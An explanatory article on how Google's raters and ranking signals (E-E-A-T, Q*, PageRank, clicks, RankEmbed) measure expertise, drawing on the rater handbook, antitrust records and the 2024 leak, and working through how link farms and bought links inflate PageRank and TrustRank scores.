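# How search engines judge expertise, and how mass-produced authority undermines their signals

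## How search engines rank pages and why publishers want to look expert

A search engine is software that finds web pages, records their contents and returns an ordered list of them in response to a query. Google, the most widely used search engine, works in three stages. In the first, crawling, automated programs follow links from pages they have already visited to new ones and download the text, images and video they find. In the second, indexing, Google analyses each page, groups near-identical pages, picks one to represent each group and stores the result in a very large database. In the third, serving, or ranking, the software searches that database for pages that match a query and puts them in order. Many pages do not get through all three stages, and Google does not guarantee that any page will. Companies can buy advertisements, which Google labels, but they cannot buy a higher position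 among the unpaid results.

### Relevance and trust

Ranking combines two different judgements. One is relevance, or whether a page is about what the person asked for, and software can judge much of this from the page itself. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, an explanation for the general public, gives the example of a search for "change laptop brightness", which should still find the manufacturer's page on how to "adjust" it. A good result for "dogs" should offer more than the word itself, such as pictures or a list of breeds. Google also uses anonymised data on how earlier searchers behaved.

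The other judgement is whether a reader should believe the page. This is harder because most of the evidence is not on the page. A liver specialist and a copywriter who has read a few articles by liver specialists may write almost the same paragraph about fatty liver disease, but the specialist would have noticed a mistake. In its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), an overview of how it tests its results, Google concedes that its systems often cannot tell from words or images alone whether something is exaggerated or incorrect. According to E-Commerce Times' *Google Reveals Its Game Plan for Fighting Disinformation*, Google had similarly acknowledged in a 2019 paper on disinformation that algorithms cannot determine whether a piece on current events is true, or what its author intended, by scanning the text.

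Language models have become much better at checking claims since then. But checking one page against others still requires judging which of the others are reliable.

Search engines therefore rely on proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for qualities nobody can measure directly. A ranking signal is any measured property of a page, site or author that a search engine uses to order results. In a post on information quality, Google reports that sites which demonstrate expertise and authoritativeness on a topic are less likely to publish false information, so systems that detect those characteristics will tend to turn up reliable pages. That is reasonable, but it describes sites as Google found them, and the correlation may weaken once publishers know which signs Google looks for.

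The link is the oldest of these proxies. Search engines treat a link from one page to another as a small endorsement, and give it more weight when many good links point to the linking page. Google launched with a system based on this idea, PageRank, and still lists a much changed version of it among its core ranking systems.

Site reputation is the standing a whole site has earned, and it can raise the rank of any page there. Google's spam policies describe a general presumption that individual pages, including new ones, match the overall quality of the rest of the domain. The presumption is useful for a page such as a new article on a hospital's website, which nobody has had time to link to.

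Author credentials and mentions in the press are the other two main proxies. Credentials include degrees, job history and published work. Google treats it as a good sign when other prominent websites "link or refer to" a page, so a press mention may count even without a link. Google asks human reviewers to look for credentials and press coverage. It is harder to establish how far its ranking software measures either one, and the best evidence comes from Google's own documents and court records.

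### What E-E-A-T means

Google's vocabulary for trust comes from a handbook it writes for quality raters, people whom outside firms pay to score search results. In late 2023 Google counted about 16,000 raters, working in more than 80 languages. In a typical task, a rater sees two sets of results for the same search, one with a proposed change to the ranking software and one without, and explains which is better and why. Raters also score single pages on two scales that roughly correspond to relevance and trust. "Needs Met" covers how useful a result is for a given search, and "Page Quality" covers how well the page achieves its purpose. Google uses the scores in bulk to decide whether a change is an improvement and to give its systems examples of good and bad results, and no single score moves a page up or down.

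E-E-A-T stands for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, the four qualities raters consider when judging a page. Google added the last three together in version 5.0 of the handbook, dated March 2014, which leaked that summer. Search Engine Watch's *Google Search Quality Guidelines Now Reward Expertise, Authority, Trust* covered the additions in detail. Google added experience in the edition of 15 December 2022, and Google (2022) explained that it wanted raters to value content from people who had used a product or visited a place.

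The 2014 handbook included this idea before the letter was added, calling it "everyday expertise". Its example was a forum where people described how long their relatives had lived with liver cancer. They were experts in what had happened to them, but specific medical advice still had to come from doctors or other health professionals.

Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the September 2025 edition of the handbook, defines the four as follows.

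- **Experience** is first-hand or life experience of the topic. A review by someone who has used the product has it.
- **Expertise** is the necessary knowledge or skill. Google contrasts rewiring advice from an electrician with rewiring advice from an enthusiast for antique homes.
- **Authoritativeness** is being known as a go-to source, as the official government page is for passport renewals.
- **Trust** is the extent to which the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

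Google treats trust as the most important part of E-E-A-T, with experience, expertise and authoritativeness supporting it. A very experienced scammer whom everyone regards as the leading authority on running scams still has low E-E-A-T, because scams are untrustworthy.

Raters consider the page itself, what the site or author claims about itself, and what independent sources report. When a site's account of itself conflicts with that of reputable outsiders, Google tells raters to believe the outsiders. That instruction largely explains why outside testimony is commercially valuable.

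Raters apply these standards most strictly to topics that Google calls "Your Money or Your Life", or YMYL. These are subjects where bad content could significantly harm people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society, which includes elections and trust in public institutions. Whether a topic qualifies is a matter of degree. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly do, a weather forecast might, and a list of music award winners does not. One test Google suggests is whether a careful person would look for an expert, to avoid harm, before acting on the information. If most people would be happy to ask a friend, the topic is probably not YMYL.

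### The trade in links

Google does not sell places in its unpaid results, so companies that want to appear there spend money on the things that affect ranking, including links from other sites. Getting such links in order to rank higher is called link building. Link buyers are businesses that earn money from search visitors, such as online shops, lenders, casinos and makers of health products, and they often work through a marketing agency. The sellers control pages that search engines already rate well, and they range from bloggers to the commercial departments of large publications.

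Some link building is ordinary promotion, such as publishing useful statistics and telling reporters about them. Google forbids other practices, many of them paid. Companies pay cash for a link or for a post that contains one, send a reviewer a free product in return for an article with a link, swap links with partners, run software that plants links automatically, and leave links in forum comments. They also pay for articles that look like journalism. Such an article, published for a client without any notice that it is an advertisement, is called a placement.

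A buyer can also acquire an existing reputation by purchasing a web address after its owner lets it lapse. Google's examples include casino content on an elementary school's former website and commercial medical products on a medical charity's former website.

Google accepts paid links as a normal part of advertising on the web, provided the site owner adds a tag ("nofollow" or "sponsored") to the link's code so that the link passes on no ranking credit. Many buyers want only the ranking credit, so there is a market for links without the tag.

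A quotation in a newspaper is one of the most valuable things a link builder can get. Newspapers tend to have old, heavily linked sites, so a link from one counts for more than a link from an unknown blog. Google also tells its raters to research a site's reputation by searching for what people other than its owner have written, which includes newspaper articles. An editor apparently thought the person quoted was worth quoting, and readers assume that somebody checked. That person can then list the newspaper on a profile page as a credential, which may help win the next quotation.

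A reporter on a deadline gets a usable quote from an apparent expert, and the company gets a link, so neither needs to pay the other. Any payment usually goes to whoever introduced them.

### Answers in place of lists

On a traditional results page, readers see a list of sites, recognise some of the names, open one or two and form an opinion. An AI answer engine does much of this for them by retrieving web pages and having a language model write one answer that cites some of those pages. Google has two such features. AI Overviews are summaries on the results page, which Google's *AI features and your website* says are meant to give people "the gist" of a complicated question along with links to explore. AI Mode does more searching for each question. Google, quoted in Aleyda Solis' *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*, says it breaks a question into subtopics and sends out many queries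 at once. Someone who asks whether supplements help a fatty liver might set off separate searches about clinical trials, side effects and particular brands, without seeing any of them.

Written answers change what publishers compete for. A high position in a list of results brings visitors to the site, where they see its layout, advertisements and name. In a written answer, the publisher instead wants a citation, or just to have its brand appear as a recommendation. Readers may never open the page behind the recommendation, so they may never notice that it looks odd.

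Marketers call the work of getting a brand or page into these answers generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation (SEO), the older practice of getting pages to rank. The two overlap a good deal, since the system has to find a page before the language model can use it. In a guide for site owners, which PPC Land dates to 15 May 2026, Google says the best practices for SEO remain relevant to its AI features. Google's definition of spam now covers attempts to manipulate the AI answers as well as the rankings.

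### A seller of liver supplements

Suppose a small company sells a capsule that it claims supports the liver. It wants to appear when people search for help with fatty liver disease, and it wants AI answer engines to mention the capsule by name. Health is a YMYL topic, so the standard is high. In Google's table of examples for raters, a forum where patients describe how they are coping with liver cancer treatment is valuable for the experience they share, while information on treatment options and life expectancy is best left to experts. Similarly, the company's customers may write about how they felt after a month of capsules, but advice about the disease needs to come from an expert, or at least appear to.

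Going by what Google tells raters to look for, and by what it has published about ranking, the company would want:

- a named author with a medical degree, a hospital post and published research, ideally with co-authors who are themselves well known;
- a site that makes clear who runs it and how to reach them, since a complete lack of this information on a health page is enough for the lowest rating;
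- articles that agree with established medical opinion;
- a large number of detailed customer reviews;
- links from clinics, health charities and medical publishers;
- news stories that quote the company's expert;
- a recommendation from a professional society, which Google regards as strong evidence of a good reputation;
- pages on other, apparently independent sites that list the capsule among the best, for an AI answer engine to find and repeat.

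The company can write the author page, the contact details and the articles itself, but it needs other people for the reviews, links, quotations and recommendations. An honest firm with a real liver specialist could collect most of the list over some years. A firm without one might try to invent a specialist and pay for the rest. The two firms could look much alike to a search engine, and nothing on the list shows whether the capsule does anything for the liver.

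Honest publishers can also want to look expert. A good doctor with a small website may have no press coverage and hardly any links. Google tells raters that a small site's lack of reputation information isn't evidence of high or low quality, but that they should then pay extra attention to everything else, especially on YMYL topics. Competent people lose visitors to better-promoted rivals, so they have an ordinary business reason to build the same signals.

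Nobody can see all the evidence on how often the dishonest firm succeeds. Google has the ranking weights, the clicks and the results of its own tests. It made more than 4,725 changes to search in 2022, and it tests proposed changes on a small share of users, usually 0.1% or less at first, before a wider launch. It publishes only a little of this and has good reason to keep the rest from spammers, so outsiders can learn much more from official documents and court records about what Google measures than about how well those measures work. Companies that sell SEO tools collect large numbers of search results, but they also sell remedies for the problems they find. Academic researchers can work out in theory when a signal should fail and can run controlled experiments, though usually on a system they have set up themselves.

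Reporters can prove that a particular quoted expert does not exist, but not how many other quoted experts are fake. Investigators who map networks of paid articles see only the networks they managed to trace, and the record of Google's penalties and spam updates covers only what Google caught and chose to announce. An experiment in which a forged credential changes an AI system's answer does not establish that forged credentials are common, and a count of machine-written pages in search results does not show whether anyone believed them.

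## What Google's documents and court records show about measuring expertise

Google publishes a handbook for its quality raters and advice for people who run websites, both of which bear on expertise. Outsiders also have material Google never meant to publish, including records from the antitrust case *United States v. Google* and internal documentation that leaked in May 2024. The handbook is the best guide to what Google wants, while the court record comes nearest to showing what its software measures.

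### How raters treat real and invented experts

According to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026), the current handbook is the 182-page edition of 11 September 2025. A rater judging page quality first checks whether the page has a harmful purpose, or misleads people about its purpose or about who is responsible for it. If so, the rater gives it the bottom grade, Lowest. Otherwise the rater uses a slider to grade how well the page achieves its purpose, with five grades and half-steps between them. E-E-A-T is one of several considerations behind that single grade, along with the quality of the main content and the reputation of the site and author.

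A page with an invented author fails at the screening stage if the rater notices. Google's examples of deception include AI-generated articles under made-up author profiles, with either a generated portrait or a misleading biography. A profile that falsely presents the author as a medical professional also receives the Lowest rating, while one that only overstates the author's expertise receives Low. Raters need only a strong suspicion, not proof.

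Google tells raters that the use of generative AI does not by itself determine a page's rating, and that someone may put a lot of effort into making original artwork with it. The Lowest rating is for pages whose content is almost entirely copied, paraphrased or automatically generated, with little effort or originality and little value for the reader, even if they credit their sources. A rater who suspects mass production looks at several pages on the site, and can give the Lowest rating without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them.

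Raters may still struggle to spot the fakes, because Google's worked examples are clumsy. In one, an article on the praying mantis drifts into discussing "praying mollusks". In another, a parenting site's terms of use describe its articles as a proof of concept for AI enthusiasts. Google also tells raters to look for leftover phrases such as "As an AI language model". A current model would rarely leave such clues in a page on fatty liver disease.

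Google requires raters to research reputation in every page quality task, and tells them to run Google searches that exclude the site's own pages (for IBM, "ibm -site:ibm.com"). If a link builder has placed an invented doctor's quotations in several newspapers, the rater's search will probably return them, and they will look like independent confirmation. Raters check with the search engine they are helping to test, so a fake that already ranks well is more likely to fool them.

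Google's raters are not specialists. Google asks them for ordinary experience of using the web in their region, a thorough knowledge of its rating handbook, and practice. In one of its examples, a page about how long flu lasts gets a Low grade because nothing shows that the author has medical expertise. An amateur who invents a medical degree risks the Lowest grade, but if the rater believes the claim, the page may be graded much higher than that of an honest amateur who claims no credentials.

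### How ratings reach the software

In 2020 Google's index held "maybe" 400 billion documents, according to *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, a report on court testimony by Nayak, then Google's vice president of search. That would be about 25 million documents for each of Google's roughly 16,000 raters, so people can judge only a tiny sample and software has to judge the rest.

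As Rijo recounts, Nayak testified in October 2023 that Google combines the ratings for each query, then averages over a sample of queries to get an "information satisfaction" score from 0 to 100 for the whole system. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point. In 2023, Google ran 124,942 side-by-side experiments with its raters and made 4,781 changes to search.

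A score like that suits decisions about whole ranking systems. If removing Wikipedia would move it by half a point, one supplement page with an invented doctor will not move it noticeably. Google could approve a change that happened to help a few hundred such pages, and its main quality measure would probably not reveal the problem. Pages that raters mistook for good ones would raise the score.

Google also gives its systems ratings as examples. The handbook does not explain how Google uses these ratings, but the court record explains part of it.

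### What Google tells site owners

Google denies giving each page or author an E-E-A-T score, though many marketers believe it does. In 2024, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Clarify E-E-A-T & Quality Rater Guidelines Documentation* quoted Google's guidance on writing helpful content, which states that E-E-A-T "isn't a specific ranking factor" but that Google finds it useful to combine several factors that can identify pages strong in those qualities. Google added that its systems give such content more weight on YMYL topics. Page One Power's *Google Aims to Clarify "E-E-A-T" and User Quality Guidelines* reproduced a post in which Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, wrote that Google had no E-E-A-T ranking score of any kind.

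Google revised that guidance at the start of October 2026. *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the revision as mainly two additions and does not mention Google withdrawing its statement about ranking factors. Search Engine Roundtable also reported that in May 2026 John Mueller of Google called the handbook insightful but "not a guide for search ranking". Google's position therefore appears unchanged. No ranking factor has that name, and Google uses an undisclosed mix of other factors instead.

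The October additions say more about what Google wants to find. "Beyond E-E-A-T", Google wrote, one of the most critical things in assessing a page is the quality of its main content, meaning whatever directly helps the page achieve its purpose. Google then lists the four attributes that raters assess:

- **Effort** is the human work that went into the content or the system behind it. Translating a poem by hand counts. Producing large amounts of text with generative AI and no oversight counts for little or nothing.
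- **Originality** is information or a point of view that other sites do not already have.
- **Talent or skill** is whatever makes the page satisfying to use, such as clear writing. Google says that somebody describing a new way to clear snow from a driveway generally needs no specialised expertise.
- **Accuracy** matters for informational pages, and on YMYL topics Google also wants agreement with expert consensus.

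All four come from the handbook, but Google warns about AI text more directly in the new guidance. The handbook's example of a lack of effort is someone running existing content through translation software to make thousands of pages, while in the new guidance Google names generative AI.

This describes what raters do, and Google does not say that its software measures any of the four. Effort would be especially hard to measure. A reader cannot see how many hours went into a paragraph, and length, fluent prose and a tidy structure, which used to be signs of effort, now take almost no work to produce.

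### Page quality in the antitrust record

The US Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020 over its dominance of search, and the court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In a *Memorandum Opinion* dated 2 September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share certain search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors. Both sides had to discuss how ranking works to argue about what such data would reveal.

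The most useful exhibits are notes of two calls in early 2025, in which Google engineers explained the system to James Allan, a computer scientist who testified as Google's expert. Google was trying not to hand over its data, so the engineers had a motive to stress how easily a rival could use it to copy Google's signals. They had much less reason to mislead Google's own expert about what the signals were. The notes are only a summary, and the court removed confidential passages from the public versions.

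Nayak took the first call. According to *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Google uses more than 100 raw signals and combines them into a smaller number of top-level ones. A top-level signal is a weighted sum of logarithms:

T = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + … + wₙ log xₙ

Each x is a raw signal and each w is its weight, though the notes do not include the weights. Google then combines the top-level signals into one score, which determines the order of results. Nayak added that each signal is monotonic, meaning that increasing it always moves a page in the same direction.

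Because of the logarithm, each additional unit of a signal adds less to the score than the one before. If a raw signal such as a count of links entered the formula this way (the notes do not show which ones do), a site going from 10 links to 100 would gain as much as one going from 1,000 to 10,000. Adding more of a favourable signal never reduces its contribution, so any penalty for forging it has to come from a different signal, such as a spam measure.

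*February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) summarizes the second call, in which Hyung-Jin Kim discussed Q* (pronounced "Q star"), Google's measure of page quality. The notes describe Q* as "the notion of trustworthiness", and Kim called it incredibly important. Q* is largely static and depends mostly on the site rather than the query, so a site has much the same quality score in every search. But the query sometimes matters, and a searcher who wants something narrow and technical may get a more technical site than the general one that would otherwise rank higher.

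So Sullivan could truthfully say that Google has no E-E-A-T score, even though it had a score for something very close to trustworthiness. The handbook and Q* share an aim, but nothing in the notes shows that Q* has separate parts for experience or expertise.

Kim started the page quality team about 17 years before the call in response to content farms, which paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Nayak similarly said that Google had judged quality partly by how many pages linked to a document, but advertisers filled large sites with useless content and engineers had to develop new signals. Nayak added that Google drops signals whose usefulness fades as the internet changes. Kim said that people still complain about quality and that AI makes the problem worse. Content farms defeated the signals of their day with 50-cent articles, and a language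 model can write an article for a fraction of that price.

Kim also called almost all the signals "hand-crafted", but the term is a little misleading. Kim explained that engineers usually take an S-shaped curve and use data to decide where its steep part should lie. For most signals they do this with regression, a statistical method that finds the settings that best fit the data. The data are page content, users' clicks and labels from human raters.

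This is how a rater's opinion gets into the ranking of pages that no rater has seen. It also makes most of Google's signals close to learned proxies, whose weights a machine-learning system fits to data instead of a person setting them by hand. Google keeps engineers involved so that they know what to fix when something breaks. Kim said that Microsoft, by contrast, builds complex systems that are hard to repair. Google made one repair after reports that a search for "did the Holocaust occur" returned a Holocaust denier first. Nayak said that Google then made changes so that reliable results would come first.

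### Links as distance from a trusted site

Kim described today's version of PageRank as a single signal "relating to distance from a known good source", which feeds into the quality score. Under this description, Google would start from sites it already trusts. Sites they link to would be one step away, sites that those link to would be two steps away, and so on.

Mehta described PageRank differently. In a passage that Hobo Web's *What is Google Pagerank?* quotes, he called it a key quality signal that captures a page's quality and authoritativeness through the frequency and importance of the links to it. For this passage he cited Allan's testimony and the notes of Kim's call, so the ruling does not independently confirm what Kim said. Elsewhere in the opinion, Mehta wrote that the court had no expertise in the business of search engines.

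The two descriptions imply different strategies for link builders. A thousand links from obscure blogs could help a company if frequency matters most, but they would do little if distance matters most, unless one of the blogs is close to a trusted site. If distance matters most, a single link from a major newspaper could bring the company most of the way to the trusted sites. Kim, who worked on the signals, is probably the better guide to the current version. Kim's description would also fit the higher prices buyers pay for newspaper links, although the notes do not name the known good sources or show how distance is converted into a score.

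Under either description, Google is measuring other people's decisions to link. An editor may link to a doctor after checking the doctor's credentials, or because the editor needed a quote before a deadline.

### Clicks and models trained on ratings

Navboost, one of Google's oldest click-based systems, counts how often people click a given page for a given query. It uses the latest 13 months of data and separates users by location and device type. Kim also described a signal that measures how long users had stayed on a page before returning to the results. These clicks mostly help Google judge relevance. Kim listed Navboost separately from quality, and Google's *Ranking for Research*, a set of internal slides apparently from 2018, treats page quality, authority and popularity as separate aspects of good search.

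Google's own staff had doubts about clicks. The slides call the link between observed user behaviour and the quality of results "tenuous", and Nayak said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because people can easily manipulate them. The first result for "currency conversion" may also get more clicks than an equally good second one just because it comes first, so a crude click signal would reinforce the existing order. An engineer developed a correction for this. Clicks also don't show whether medical advice is correct, because someone who searches for help with a fatty liver, reads a confident article and stops searching is satisfied whether or not the article was right.

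The slides are candid on some points and guarded on others. They tell staff to discuss Google's use of clicks only with people who need to know, and warn that lawyers are likely to retain their emails for lawsuits. People who expect a judge to read their words choose them carefully, so internal Google documents are not necessarily frank.

Newer signals are learned from data. RankEmbed, which Nayak described as one of Google's main signals trained with language-model methods, turns the query and the document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and scores how close the two are. It is very fast and works well on common queries, but can do poorly on rare ones. Nayak said Google trained it on a sample from one month of search data. Stan Ventures, a marketing agency summarising the court papers, reports that a version of the model, RankEmbed BERT, is trained on about 70 days of search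 data and on quality raters' scores.

If that summary is right, raters' judgements shape this model directly. The model cannot check a medical degree, and most of the raters could not either, so it would learn which pages resemble those that raters and searchers preferred, and convincing fakes would be among them. The effect may also extend beyond the list of links to answers in Google's Gemini app. Google uses FastSearch, a fast retrieval product, to find material on which the app can base answers, and Nayak's notes cite FastSearch as evidence of RankEmbed's quality.

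Trade publications drew some bolder conclusions from the ruling. PPC Land inferred that a page's content matters more than marketers had thought. Marie Haynes, a search consultant, published a list of signals that accompany each indexed page, including click-based popularity, "quality measures including authoritativeness" and a spam score. The last item is any other signal recommended by the Technical Committee, which the court created to help enforce its judgment. The list therefore looks like legal wording about what Google might have to hand over, and is weak evidence of how ranking works. Search Engine Roundtable, which published its own collection of passages, sensibly warned that the statements came from people outside Google and that Google may not currently use what they describe.

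### The 2024 leak

The leaked material was reference documentation for engineers. It lists the names of stored fields, the type of data each one holds and sometimes a short comment. iPullRank's *Secrets from the Algorithm*, an analysis by a marketing agency, quotes a whole-number field named "exactMatchDomainDemotion". The name suggests a penalty for sites whose web address repeats a search phrase. According to the comment on another field, an experimental part of Q* will read it so that engineers can quickly test new site-level components.

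The second comment, which appeared before Kim's call, is separate evidence that Q* existed and that Google was feeding site-level data into it. The leak and the court record support each other on this point.

On most other points, the leak is good evidence that Google records something but poor evidence that it affects search rankings. It names some of the x's in Nayak's formula but gives none of the weights (the w's), and a weight could be zero. Kim likewise told Allan that the documents name components of the ranking system but do not give the curves and thresholds, and are not enough to work out the system. Some fields belong to experiments that may never have launched. The documentation also covers YouTube, Google Assistant, Books and an internal calendar, so a field for an author's name could have nothing to do with web search.

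### How a page inherits its site's reputation

Google says in its public spam policies that it "generally" presumes a page to match the quality of its domain. This site-level rule works like a first guess about a page that has no links or clicks of its own yet, and it fits Kim's account of Q* as largely a property of the site. The statement is strong evidence because it appears in a policy that Google has to defend to publishers. However, "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and Google does not say how much weight it gives the presumption.

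The presumption also gives outsiders a reason to place articles on a good hospital's site. Google has a policy against publishing outsiders' material mainly to exploit a site's standing, and enforcing it has led to disputes in Europe. In the rare cases where a person reviews a section of a site under this policy, the reviewer considers whether its design and quality match the rest of the site, whether anyone takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere.

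Google gives the example of a business publication with an article that links to a shop for CBD oils. The article names no author or editor, the publication's menus don't link to it, and its text duplicates a marketplace's copy. Google would probably act against the article outside the European Economic Area. Within the area, Google may treat the section as separate from the main site and let it rank on its own merits.

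These checks establish whether the host controls the page. If a publication properly edited an article, signed it and built it into its health section, the article would pass even if its advice about the liver were wrong.

### Scoring the liver supplement page

We can now score the dishonest supplement company on the documented measures. Suppose it has invented a liver specialist, used a language model to write accurate articles under that name, and paid to appear in a newspaper. The scores below are estimates based on the descriptions of the measures, because Google keeps the weights secret.

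| Documented measure | How the dishonest page would probably do | What the measure observes |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' check of credentials | Lowest if the rater discovers the fake, and possibly High if not | A trace: claims about degrees and jobs |
| Raters' check of accuracy | Well, because a model can restate medical consensus | Correct text, which is a trace of somebody's knowledge |
| Raters' reputation search | Well, if the newspaper quotations come up | A trace: what others have published |
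| PageRank | Well with a link from a trusted newspaper, badly without one | A trace: other sites' decisions to link |
| Q* and the presumption about domains | Badly on a new site, better on an established one | A trace: the standing of other pages |
| Navboost | Well, if searchers choose the page often | A trace of popularity |
| RankEmbed | Well, if the page resembles ones that people liked | A trace of earlier judgements |

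None of these is a direct measure of knowledge. Accuracy comes closest, because somebody had to know the facts, but that person need not be the author or have any connection with the company.

In its handbook, Google suggests that a rater can recognise an expert hair stylist by watching a video of the stylist at work. The rater can observe the skill directly and judge the haircut. A liver specialist's skill lies largely in decisions about particular patients, which an article does not show and most raters could not assess. Video is also less reliable evidence than it was, because software can now generate it.

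The honest firm with a real specialist does no better on most rows, and if it is new and has never paid for promotion, it does worse on PageRank and the reputation search. Looking the doctor up in a medical register is the one check that would tell the two firms apart. Google tells raters to rely on verifiable credentials, so a diligent rater might check the register for the few pages in the sample. In the public parts of their call notes, neither Kim nor Nayak describes software that does this for the other pages.

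## Theory: when links and identities can be forged

Researchers understand the forgery of links better than that of other signals, because Google's founders published their formula for using links to score pages. Anyone can use it to calculate how much a fake page or a bought link would raise a page's score. Google has changed the formula a great deal since then, so these calculations show how forgery works and which kinds are most effective, but not how much a link raises a page's score today.

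### PageRank by hand

In 1998 Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described a prototype they had built at Stanford University and named Google. They gave the score of a page A as

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

- T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A.
- PR(T) is the score of page T.
- C(T) is the number of links going out of page T.
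- d is the damping factor, a number between 0 and 1, which they usually set to 0.85.

A page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to. Every page also gets 0.15, even if no other page links to it.

Brin and Page pictured a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links, eventually gets bored and starts again on a random page. The more often the surfer lands on a page, the higher its score. They wrote that all the scores add up to one, but if every page links somewhere, the scores from their printed formula add up to the number of pages, so the average score is 1.

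Suppose a web has four pages: a newspaper, a hospital, a blog and a shop that sells liver capsules. The newspaper and the hospital link to each other, the blog links to the shop, and the shop links to the newspaper. Each page has one outgoing link, so every C is 1. We find the scores by starting every page at 1 and repeatedly applying the formula to all four at once until the scores stop changing.

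- **Round one.** Nobody links to the blog, so it drops to 0.15. The newspaper has two incoming links and gets 0.15 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 1.85. The hospital and the shop have one each and stay at 1.
- **Round two.** The hospital gets 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 1.7225, and the shop gets 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2775. The newspaper and the blog do not move.
- **Round three.** Nothing changes, so these are the final scores.

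The hospital and the shop each have one incoming link, but the hospital scores six times as high because its link comes from the newspaper.

### What a link farm earns

A link farm is a group of pages that one person controls and uses to raise the score of a target page. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) works out the best way to build one. In that design, every supporting page links only to the target, and the target links back only to one or more supporting pages. Any links the farmer can get from outside, for instance by posting on an unmoderated bulletin board, also point to the target. The paper calls the score that arrives through these outside links leakage.

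The gain follows from two equations. Let x be the target's score, y the score of each supporting page, k the number of supporting pages and L the leakage, and let the target link back to all k pages.

y = (1 − d) + d × x/k

x = (1 − d) + d × k × y + d × L

Putting the first into the second and solving for x gives

x = [d × L + (1 − d)(d × k + 1)] / (1 − d²)

This is their first theorem, multiplied by the number of pages on the web so that an average page again scores about 1. At d = 0.85 it becomes

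x ≈ 0.54 + 0.46k + 3.06L

A hundred supporting pages give the target a score of 46, and a thousand give it 460. The supporting pages don't need merit or visitors. Each one gets 0.15 just for existing and passes 85% of that to the target. The target and its supporters then pass the score back and forth through their links, which multiplies it by 1/(1 − d²), or about 3.6.

Leakage adds much more per link to the target's score than supporting pages do. If a newspaper page has a score of 1,000 and 50 outgoing links, each link carries 20 units. One such link to the target adds 61 to its score, as much as 133 supporting pages would.

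If the shop's owner in the four-page web sets up ten supporting pages, and the shop links to them instead of to the newspaper, the shop's score rises from 0.28 to 5.59. The newspaper and the hospital fall to 1.00 each, because each now has only the other's link. A single supporting page would have lifted the shop to 1.46, ahead of both.

Link farms can raise their targets' scores further by cooperating. Two separate farms of 1,000 pages give their targets 460 each. If the targets link to each other instead of back to their supporting pages, each scores 851. The farms' total score stays the same, but less of it goes to the supporting pages, which don't need to rank.

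Cost and the risk of detection hold farmers back. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list the costs as domain registration, hosting, hardware and time. With colleagues, they had developed a test for farms that compares a site's ordinary score with the score it would have if only known good sites got points for existing. A large gap suggests a farm. On the AltaVista search engine's index for August 2003, the test picked out about 25,000 of 31 million sites, and around 95% of those were the targets of very large farms. But the test fails on targets that get most of their score through leakage, so a company that buys links from newspapers would pass.

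### TrustRank and the bought link

If the points for existing are the weakness, the obvious repair is to give them only to pages that somebody has checked. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, did this. A person inspects a small set of seed sites and keeps the good ones, and trust then flows outward along links:

t(A) = (1 − d) × s(A) + d × [t(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + t(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

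Here t is a page's trust, and s(A) is 1 divided by the number of good seeds if A is a good seed and 0 otherwise. The trust of all pages adds up to 1, again provided every page links to at least one page.

If the newspaper and the hospital are the seeds in the earlier web with the ten-page farm, each starts with 0.15 × ½ = 0.075 and receives 85% of the other's trust, so both scores settle at 0.5. No trusted page links to the shop, the blog or the farm, so all of them score 0, however many pages the shop adds.

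Now the newspaper links to the shop, perhaps because the shop paid for the link or because a reporter quoted the shop's invented liver specialist. The newspaper's trust splits between the hospital and the shop. Solving the equations again gives the newspaper 0.217 and the hospital 0.167. The link brings the shop 0.85 × 0.217/2 = 0.092, and the farm multiplies that by the same factor of 3.6, to 0.333, which makes the shop the most trusted page on this web.

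| Page | PageRank, no farm | PageRank, farm | TrustRank, farm | TrustRank, farm and one newspaper link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1.85 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Hospital | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Blog | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Shop | 0.28 | 5.59 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ten farm pages together | – | 6.26 | 0 | 0.28 |

The tiny web exaggerates the effect, since a real newspaper page splits its trust among many more links. But a farm recycles trust in a web of any size, so it is good at keeping trust that comes in from outside, even though it cannot create any.

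TrustRank relies on what Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation, the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. They knew of exceptions, such as spam in message boards and "honey pots", useful pages that spammers set up to attract links. In their seven-page illustration, one good page links to a bad one. The bad page gets a trust score of 0.13, higher than a good page's 0.12, even though the human judge had inspected and rejected it. The algorithm uses only the seeds the judge marked as good and ignores the bad ones.

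They also tested TrustRank on those 31 million AltaVista sites. An algorithm ranked the sites by how much of the web a person could reach by following links from them. The team dropped those that no major web directory listed, inspected the top 1,250 of the rest by hand and kept 178. They then sorted all sites into 20 groups, from highest score to lowest, and checked a sample. Almost 20% of the usable sites in PageRank's second-highest group were spam, while TrustRank's top five groups had virtually none.

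That is a strong result for the web of 2003, but one of the researchers did all the judging, which they admitted risked bias. Spammers had also built their sites to beat other ranking methods, so nobody yet had a reason to pay extra for a link from a site near the seeds.

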